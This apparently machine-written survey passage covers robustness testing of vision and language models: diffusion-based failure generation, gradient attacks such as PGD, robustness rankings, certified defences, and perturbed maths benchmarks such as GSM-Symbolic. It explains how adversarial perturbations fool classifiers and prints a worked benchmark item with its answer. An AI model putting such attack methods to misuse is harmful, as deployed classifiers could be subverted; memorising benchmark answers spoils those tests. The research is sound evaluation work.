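Adversarial training on small pixel changes made the networks much harder to fool by changing fine details but much easier to fool by changing coarse features. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned to ignore texture must depend more on large shapes and colours, some of which are also unreliable. This is plausible, but the adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on ImageNet (55% to 58%, against 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50), so their correct answers may already have been easier to change. On handwritten digits, adversarial training made no difference to how easily changes to coarse features fooled the networks.

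The perturbation sizes are only upper limits on the smallest change that alters the output, because the search doesn't always find the smallest one. For three of the four classifiers, the search found a larger perturbation when it could use all 18 points than when it could use only the middle six, even though every perturbation of those six was still available.

### Steering a diffusion model to a chosen failure

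Diffusion models can draw more complicated scenes than the generators above, but they lack StyleGAN's convenient channels. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, describe a program called HyNeA that controls the failure instead of the feature. It attaches a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model to the original, through connections that start at zero, so at first the copy has no effect. HyNeA generates a picture $X_0$ from random noise and runs the tested model on it. It then adjusts the copy's weights to lower

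$$\mathcal L=\lVert X-X_0\rVert_F+\mathrm{CE}(F(X),t)$$

where $X$ is the new picture, the first term measures how much the pixels have changed, and the second is low when the tested model gives the chosen wrong answer $t$. This resembles a guidance function, but the aim is one picture close to $X_0$, not a varied sample.

The baselines were Mimicry and the diffusion version of GIFTbench, a program from *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024). GIFTbench randomly alters and recombines latent vectors and keeps those on which the classifier is least sure of the right answer. Each method produced ten tests per class. The table gives the share of tests that changed the tested model's answer or, for driving scenes, the average share of detections changed.

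| Task | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures, three classifiers | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| Face attributes | 100% | 1% | 47% |
| Driving scenes | 100% | not tested | 72% |

On ImageNet, HyNeA also produced the intended wrong answer every time. It needed about 16 to 25 runs of the tested model per test, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. Running time fell by less, because each run has to calculate gradients back through the whole diffusion process.

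A changed answer can be correct. If HyNeA draws glasses on a face and the classifier then reports glasses, the classifier is right, but the test still counts as a success. On faces, the classifier's answers also changed for 11% of the attributes that HyNeA was not targeting, or about four of the other 39, so HyNeA's pictures are poor evidence about any single feature.

Weissl and colleagues asked people to judge the ImageNet pictures, and 20 gave valid responses.

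| | Original class still present | Realism (0 to 1) | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |

By these judgements, about a fifth of HyNeA's apparent failures may not be real failures, and most of Mimicry's are not real failures. HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry is large, but the exact rates are uncertain because people saw only 20 different pictures from HyNeA and four from GIFTbench, and their agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement).

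### How many generated tests are valid?

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if it doesn't look realistic. A valid image may still have changed class. If a classifier doesn't label an image generated from a 9 as a 9, the image may still be a 9, may have become a 4, or may be a scribble, and only the first case is evidence of an error.

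In one study of five test generators, 220 people judged the output, with two people per image. Images on which the two disagreed about validity were discarded. One of the generators, Feature Perturbations, matches the description of Dunn and colleagues' method. All its tests started from a single class per dataset.

| Starting class | Valid | Valid images that kept their class | Usable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
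| Handwritten 5 | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| House-number 5 | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Pizza (ImageNet) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On handwritten digits, nearly half of the apparent errors were images that people no longer read as a 5. The result for pizza is encouraging, but it comes from 20 images and is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

As a safeguard, Dunn and colleagues had five people judge every picture before and after the perturbation, and took the majority vote. In a typical experiment, the judges rejected 53 of 192 unperturbed pictures because BigGAN had failed to generate the intended class.

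Automatic checks need less human effort but are less reliable. Riccio and Tonella tried two validators that measure how well an autoencoder trained on the original data can reconstruct an image. The validators' results matched human judgments 78% of the time. On ImageNet, however, they classified every image as valid, including some from a generator called Sinvad that people judged to show no real object. The two human judges agreed on ten Sinvad images and rated four of them invalid.

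A better generator helps when the images are complicated. In a study with 364 human evaluations, Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with three kinds of generator. Simpler generators were good enough for digits, but on harder tasks such as ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid images that kept their class.

Chen and colleagues do not report what share of Detect's images are invalid. They chose a step size that makes a visible change without obvious distortion, and the labelling model can answer "ambiguous" if a picture is unclear. They also pulled each random face towards the generator's average face, which improves image quality. This makes malformed faces rarer, but it also makes unusual faces rarer, and a classifier that is 99.7% accurate on ordinary photographs may well make most of its errors on unusual faces.

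## Adversarial perturbations and the features they exploit

Detect changes a picture along directions that a person can usually name, such as eyebrow height. An evaluator can instead search the raw pixels for any small change that makes the model err. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and it is usually too slight for a person to notice, so the correct label stays the same.

### The worst case near an input

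Accuracy on a shifted test set is an average over new inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right under every perturbation up to a size $\varepsilon$:

$$a_{\text{rob}}=\mathbb E_S\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

The norm $\lVert\delta\rVert$ measures the size of the perturbation $\delta$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value in the image, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The worst perturbation differs between inputs and between models, so there is no fixed test set to download.

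An invented linear classifier shows how such small changes add up. Its input is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results to a constant, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. Suppose a picture scores +0.5. An attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change moves the score by only 0.0003, but they all push the same way:

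$$0.5-3072\times0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx-0.46$$

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their total effect has a standard deviation of 0.017, so the score would stay close to 0.5. A model can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail under attack. The gap widens in larger pictures with similar weights, because the worst-case effect grows in proportion to the number of values, while the random effect grows only with its square root.

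A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but the gradient of its loss $L$ gives the direction in which to change each one at the current input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls any value that has moved too far back to the limit. Despite the name, the search climbs the loss. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses this step under another name, mostly with $\alpha=0.15\,\varepsilon$ and 20 repetitions when the attacker can see inside the model. Seven steps can take a value to its limit, and the others let the search change course as the gradient changes.

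### Attacks, defences and rankings

PGD can miss a perturbation that a better search would find, so robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. A weak attack can therefore make a defence look more effective than it is. A defence can also raise the measured accuracy without making the model more robust, for example by flattening the gradients until they are too small to guide PGD.

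AutoAttack is the standard answer to this problem. It combines four attacks that need no tuning, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one, Square Attack, uses no gradients. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures originally claimed for defences. They built a public ranking on it, with a fixed perturbation size for each dataset.

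The RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 includes four published defences that are 89% to 94% accurate on ordinary images but have a robust accuracy between 0% and 1.4%. Two appeared at major conferences. AutoAttack can be too weak. The MeanSparse defence scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but an attack adapted to the defence lowered the score to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

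The models near the top all use adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_S\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The table shows the progress so far. Its ImageNet figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which used Swin-L, one of the strongest robust models available. The figures are based on 1,000 images, so the robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

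| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ limit | Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Highest-ranked | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Highest-ranked | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists a 2024 model as the best on CIFAR-10. That model was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, yet adversarial perturbations make it misclassify a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

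Vision-language models such as CLIP need different defences, because training them from scratch on perturbed images takes a lot of computation. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) groups existing defences into three types: fine-tuning the image encoder on perturbed images, learning better prompts, and correcting the input at test time. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and tested it on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. Under attack, a correct caption ranked first for 37.9% of the images and the correct image ranked first for 26.9% of the captions, which were 3.0 and 2.6 points above the best earlier methods. These results are not comparable with those in the table, because picking one caption out of a large collection is much harder than choosing among ten classes.

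### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations alter patterns that predict the label but that people can't see or make sense of. Many researchers had previously treated the perturbations as a quirk of high-dimensional inputs or overfitting.

For them a feature is any function $h$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

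$$\mathbb E[y\,h(x)]>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}y\,h(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second.

Suppose two quantities separate cats from dogs. The first averages +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. A perturbation can move either quantity by 0.1. A classifier that uses the first quantity is almost always right on ordinary pictures and almost always wrong under attack. One that uses the second is right 89% of the time on ordinary pictures and 87% under attack. Ordinary training optimises only accuracy on ordinary pictures, so it favours the first quantity. Adversarial training favours the second, which lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 11 points.

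The first quantity is spurious by Chen and colleagues' definition, but it isn't an interpretable feature, because nobody can name it or check for it by looking.

The main evidence that real datasets contain such features is an experiment with labels that look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random and use a small perturbation to make the classifier output that class.
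3. Relabel the image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "ship".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Test it on the original test images, without perturbations and with their correct labels.

To a person, the labels in the new training set look like random mistakes. The network trained on it still scored 63.3% on the real test set, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The same experiment on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real ships and help identify them.

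"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes training a network on CIFAR-10 images that were adversarially perturbed toward a wrong class and labeled as that class. In a stricter version of the experiment, every class has its own fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as ships. The visible features then perfectly predict the wrong label. A network that learned from them would call real dogs ships and score about 0% on the original test set, but the trained network scored 43.7%.

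The reverse experiment used gradient descent to make new training images that matched the originals only in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was substantially robust, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training procedure.

The account also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same faint patterns from similar data. In line with this, perturbations from the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images.

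### Objections

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, notes that a perturbation towards "ship" may contain a faint trace of a ship's visible features. He found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-target experiment. This weakens the 63.3% result more than the 43.7% result, because with fixed labels the faint trace of a ship would have to outweigh a whole, clearly visible dog in the same picture.

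Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. A new network trained on them learned nothing that worked on real images, so the perturbations evidently exploit an accident of one network rather than a pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept the example but reply that they had claimed only that useful non-robust features are one cause of adversarial vulnerability, and that a network free to use such features will remain vulnerable even without the other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that exploit non-robust features from those that don't, and calls the latter "adversarial bugs". Finding a perturbation therefore doesn't establish which kind it is. Trying it on independently trained networks is a simple first check.

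Other critics doubt that the patterns are as alien as the original paper suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, so a perturbation might imitate the few pixels that matter most in a whisker. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test than a classification score. If the patterns are as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

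A rival explanation starts from the way networks store features. ResNet-18, for instance, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 internal numbers, so it can't give each class a direction perpendicular to all the others. Researchers call this overlap superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $\mathbf v_i$ (of length one), the network's reading of feature $j$ is

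$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,\mathbf v_i\!\cdot\!\mathbf v_j$$

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that the total interference is small on natural inputs, because few features are active at once, but that an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose every other feature overlaps with "ship" by 0.05. Five features at full strength add 0.25 to the reading, but 200 features at a strength of 0.1 add 1.0, and each of those changes could be too faint to see. Small changes to many features add up just as small changes to many pixels do in a linear classifier.

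*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause. The relabelling experiment seems harder for this view to explain, because a second network could learn about real ships from another network's interference only if the two networks' features overlap in similar ways. That is possible but needs its own explanation. The causes don't exclude one another, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes in a large modern model.

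### Does resistance to small perturbations carry over?

If adversarial training removes a network's dependence on fragile patterns, it might also help when the data change for other reasons. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested this on small medical images from five collections. They first repeated the relabelling experiment. On tissue slides, the network trained on apparently mislabelled images scored 59%, compared with 11% for guessing. They then compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on images corrupted by, for example, blur, noise or altered contrast. The scores are averages over classes.

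| Images | Training | Source accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered scores by 10 to 12 points on these source images and raised them by 21 to 33 points on the corrupted ones. Scores under corruption improved for four of the five collections, all except the chest X-rays for pneumonia. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for audio too.

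Mouton and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of their work. They didn't try the obvious alternative of altering the training images in similar ways, and they didn't test natural shifts. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models on shifted data and, for comparison, included CARD-Deck, the leading method in RobustBench's separate ranking for common corruptions. Its shifted score on CIFAR-10 gives equal weight to corruptions and to natural shifts such as newly collected images.

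| | Source accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Source accuracy under attack | Shifted accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The architectures differ, so the comparison is rough. But CARD-Deck was 19 points more accurate on shifted data despite having almost no resistance to attack, so a model can have one kind of robustness almost entirely without the other. Taori and colleagues had already found practically no correlation between resistance to attacks and effective robustness to the natural shift in ImageNetV2.

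Adversarial training plausibly helps when a shift damages fine detail, as blur and noise do, because it makes the network rely less on that detail. A new background doesn't damage fine detail, and the evidence there leans against adversarial training. Adversarially trained ResNets were unusually sensitive to noise in the background, and changes to coarse features fooled adversarially trained networks more easily than ordinary ones.

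Li and colleagues mainly tested whether resistance to attack holds when the data change. On shifted data, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the perturbation, 20 points with an $\ell_2$ limit, and 27 points on ImageNet. Individual models could lose much more than the average. When the images also contained Gaussian noise, one model's accuracy under attack fell by 46 points, compared with an average of 9.

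They also report that more robust models lose more percentage points. Averaged over shifted data and unfamiliar attacks, the top CIFAR-10 model in their main table fell 31 points, from 70.7% to 40.1%, and the bottom one fell 18, from 43.3% to 25.0%. The relative losses are nearly equal, however, at 43% and 42%, so the top model isn't meaningfully more fragile.

For most shifts, a straight line predicts robust accuracy on shifted data from robust accuracy on source data. By extending the line, Li and colleagues estimate that a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures would reach only 43% robust accuracy on the shifted ones. No model is close to perfect robustness, so the estimate relies on a long extrapolation. It is better evidence that current methods gain slowly on shifted data than that 43% is a true limit.

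Robustness carries over well between attacks of the same type. Robustness at one perturbation size and norm explained over 70% of the variance in robustness at another. But on CIFAR-10, robustness to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations explained almost none of the variance in robustness to an attack that slightly bends the image instead of altering its colour values. It better predicted robustness to an attack that recolours the image. Calling a model "adversarially robust" therefore means little without specifying the set of perturbations.

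Robustness also does not make a network classify as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by two of four robust ImageNet models, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each model matched the human choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority vote of other participants matched it 85% to 87% of the time. The models had to average one half, because exactly one of each pair can match, but none did clearly better than the others. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

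### A certificate and its limits

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so some researchers also prove a lower limit. One small network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, and the best known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But its accuracy on unperturbed images is only 44.73%.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a method that works with any base classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the picture and returns the class that $f$ gives most often. If $f$ gives the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

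$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Shifting the picture by $\delta$ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by $\delta$, and if the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one. The proof uses this overlap to limit how much the probability of the top class can change. With two classes, it can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $\lVert\delta\rVert$ reaches $R$. $R$ is the largest radius that can be proved from the class probabilities alone. In practice the evaluator estimates these probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

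With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the radius allows each to change by less than half a brightness step if all change equally. Replacing the background could change half the values by 0.3 each, which has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 82, or 128 times the radius. Certifying that change at the same probabilities would require a $\sigma$ of about 64 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no picture would be recognisable under that much noise. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct, so if $g$ labels a cat "dog", every picture within the radius is certified as "dog" too.

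### What a failure says about interpretable features

Almost every ordinary network scores about 0% under a pixel attack, whether it relies on the background heavily or hardly at all. Failing the attack is therefore poor evidence of how much such a network uses backgrounds, colours or any other nameable feature.

Confining the perturbation to the background doesn't solve this. In the linear example, suppose half of the 3,072 values belong to the background. Changing only those values reverses the decision once the limit rises from 8 to about 8.3 steps. The attack succeeds because there are many background pixels, even though the classifier gives them no special weight and has learned nothing about grass or snow.

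A failure shows that a model is sensitive to a particular feature if the attacker could change only that feature. For example, if an attacker can only rotate a picture, and some angle changes the model's prediction from "cat" to "dog", the model is sensitive to rotation, at least on that picture.

The perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks may be easier to interpret, because training has discouraged these networks from relying on faint patterns. Mouton and colleagues compared heatmaps from a robust network and an ordinary one for a single kidney scan. The robust network's heatmap concentrated on the relevant anatomy and stayed stable under attack, while the ordinary network's looked almost like noise. This is only one example, and a sensible heatmap doesn't guarantee that the network classifies unfamiliar images as people would.

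Pixel attacks are more useful for checking explanations. If an evaluator claims that a model's output depends only on ear shape, fur colour and background, a perturbation that reverses the output without changing any of the three shows that the list is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of an ordinary network can be both faithful and made up entirely of features that people understand. The evaluator can't tell from the reversal alone how much the missing patterns matter on ordinary inputs. Mouton and colleagues' comparison gives a rough idea for medical images, where discouraging models from using such patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 2 to 12 points.

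## Reworded and renumbered problems for language models

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph without anyone noticing, but any change to a sentence is visible, and changing a single word can change the right answer. People who test language models therefore usually edit a text by a rule that also determines the new right answer. The simplest result is a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one respect. A template produces many texts, because it has slots for names, numbers or phrases. If it comes with a formula for the answer, it is a symbolic version of the problem. Here is an invented one:

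*[Name] buys [n] boxes of [k] pencils and gives away [g]. How many pencils are left?*

The answer is $nk-g$, provided that $g$ is no larger than $nk$. With 20 names and ten values for each number, this template gives up to 20,000 problems. Changing the name doesn't affect the answer, while changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method. Adding a distractor, such as "Two of the boxes are blue", changes neither the answer nor the method. If a model fails only when the name changes, it is sensitive to a task-irrelevant feature. If it fails when the numbers change, the reason may be that the new arithmetic is harder.

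### Minimal pairs and checklists

HANS, a test set from 2019, tests for a shortcut in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model can do well on ordinary data by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. HANS includes pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer".

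CheckList, published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, covers many capabilities, such as handling negation, synonyms and the order of events. It has three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple examples that any competent model should get right. Invariance tests make a change that preserves the correct label and check that the model's answer stays the same. Directional expectation tests make a change that alters the label and check that the answer changes.

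By 2023, some shifted test sets for language were no longer difficult. For *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from recent publications and fine-tuned 19 models on the training sets. For 14 pairs, at least one model scored over 90% on the source test set and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted one. A new training method has little room to show an improvement on those 14.

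Tests aimed at a particular weakness stayed difficult for longer. Among models with a source accuracy of at least 85%, the best score on the HANS pairs with reused words was 98.9%, but the best scores on its other two parts were 71.2% and 70.3%. (The paper's table also gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake if the three parts are the same size.) Models that detect duplicate questions all scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but some scored barely above 50% on CheckList.

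A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, so evaluators also need edits that change the right answer. Contrast sets are small groups of such edits, and a model gets credit only if it answers every example in a group correctly. Gupta and colleagues found that Flan-T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, did much worse when scored this way than on the original examples alone.

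### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school maths problems. Because it is public, models may have trained on its test questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made new versions as follows:

1. Take 100 test problems and replace their names and numbers with variables.
2. Give each variable a range, with conditions that keep the problem sensible. For example, a total must divide evenly if the answer has to be a whole number.
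3. Check that the original values meet the conditions and produce the original answer.
4. Draw 50 versions of each problem, which gives 50 parallel tests of 100 questions.
5. Have people check ten versions per template, and any question that fewer than two models answer correctly.

GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, with eight worked examples at the start of each prompt. Scores varied across the 50 test sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 models, accuracy on the original problems was near the top of the range, which could mean that the models had seen those problems in training. The average drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, however. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

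Adding one or two clauses that require extra work, such as a discount on large bills, also lowered accuracy. This is weak evidence of fragility because the added work makes the problems harder. Adding irrelevant clauses is a better test. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

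Irrelevant clauses of this kind lowered every model's accuracy, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. The researchers then added eight worked solutions to the prompt, all for the same problem but with different numbers and no irrelevant clause. This did not restore the accuracy of the models they examined most closely, though it helped some weaker ones a lot.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The kiwi error fits this, since a number in a school problem usually has to be used in the calculation. But it also fits a narrower explanation, that the models had learned to expect no useless information in school problems. Human scores on the same problems would help show how misleading the wording is.

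### Did accuracy really fall?

Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the variation in scores across the 50 tests as a sign of fragility and say that a student who understood the mathematics would not show it. But suppose a student understands everything and has a 5% chance of a careless slip on each question. Their scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 10 points.

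Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) criticised the paper on statistical grounds soon after it appeared, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*. The 2025 version, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), warns more generally that evaluations without basic statistics can inspire too much confidence in results that would not replicate.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. For each one they fitted

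$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{correct})=\beta_0+\beta_1 v+u_i$$

where $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original problem, and $u_i$ is the difficulty of template $i$. The 50 versions of a problem share one $u_i$, so the analysis does not treat them as 50 independent problems. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers resampled whole templates 2,000 times.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change at the 5% level. Chance would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so some of the changes are probably real, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that renaming and renumbering hurt models in general.

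It also does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because there is only one original version of each problem. A model that always solves 70 of the templates and solves half the versions of the other 30 has an expected accuracy of 85%, but its score on any one set of 100 versions has a standard error of 2.7 points. A true drop of 3 points from the originals would therefore be hard to detect without more templates, even with a million new versions of the existing ones.

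The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a question:

$$\gamma=\sum_n \log_{10} n$$

A question containing 20 and 300 has $\gamma=1.30+2.48=3.78$. When the analysis included $\gamma$, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For those models, harder arithmetic may explain the drop better than reliance on familiar wording.

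The format of the worked examples also mattered. The researchers tried four other formats, two in ordinary language and two in which the model writes a short program. For five of the eight affected models, the change was not significant in any of the four. This makes a general inability to reason a less likely explanation, but it doesn't prove that the effect disappeared, since a small change in an estimate can move a result across the 5% significance threshold.

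The re-evaluation did not cover irrelevant clauses, so it does not affect the largest drops in GSM-Symbolic. Those results are also old and come mostly from models with at most 27 billion parameters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post about 2026's frontier models, says that no follow-up had explicitly shown that the problem was solved.

Two successors deliberately change the difficulty of problems. MATH-Perturb (2025) makes simple and hard edits to competition problems. Simple edits leave the original solution method valid, while hard edits make it fail. A model that reuses a memorised method therefore gets the hard version wrong. A model can also fail on a hard edit because the new problem requires more mathematics, so the simple edits are a useful comparison. Logic-preserving difficulty scaling (Mondorf et al., 2026) is a related template method that, as its name indicates, makes problems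 harder while preserving their logic.

### Olympiad problems with new numbers

Newer models solve most grade-school problems, so *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies symbolic templates to 180 olympiad-level problems. In one template, the bisector of angle $B$ in triangle $ABC$ meets side $AC$ at $X$. Another point $Y$ on the circle through $A$, $B$ and $X$ is as far from $C$ as $X$ is, and the line $XY$ meets $BC$ at $E$. The model must write the length $BE$ as a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms and give $m+n$.

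The template works for any triangle with $CA>BC$ and $BC>2AB$. The table shows the working for a version with $BC=24$, $CA=28$ and $AB=8$, where $B'$ is the second point where the line $BC$ meets the circle.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $CX$, from the angle bisector | $BC\cdot CA/(BC+AB)$ | 21 |
| Product of the distances from $C$ to the circle along $CA$ | $CX\cdot CA$ | 588 |
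| $CB'$, since the product is the same along $CB$ | $588/BC$ | 24.5 |
| $CE$ | $(BC\cdot CB'+CX^2)/(BC+CB')$ | 2058/97 |
| $BE$ | $BC-CE$ | 270/97 |

The answer is $270+97=367$. Other side lengths give other answers by the same argument, so a memorised answer is useless.

The program that calculates the answers can be wrong. The one published with this template finds the fraction closest to $BE$ with a denominator below 1,000. The triangle with $BC=25$, $CA=31$ and $AB=12$ meets the stated conditions, but its $BE$ is $127500/34891$, so the program would mark a correct answer as wrong. The evaluator has to exclude such triangles or have the program calculate with exact fractions.

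The researchers had tried seven kinds of change when they announced the challenge:

- rewording the problem
- renaming its variables or objects
- moving the same mathematics to another setting
- adding plausible but irrelevant information
- adding typing errors
- making expert edits that keep the answer but exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions
- removing a premise, so that the problem has no solution

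They published these examples of drops in accuracy:

| Model | Problem | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | bbd91e | No solution | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | a1d40b | No solution | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71beb6 | Expert edit | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | 057f8a | New setting | 60% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | 057f8a | Irrelevant information | 60% | 20% |
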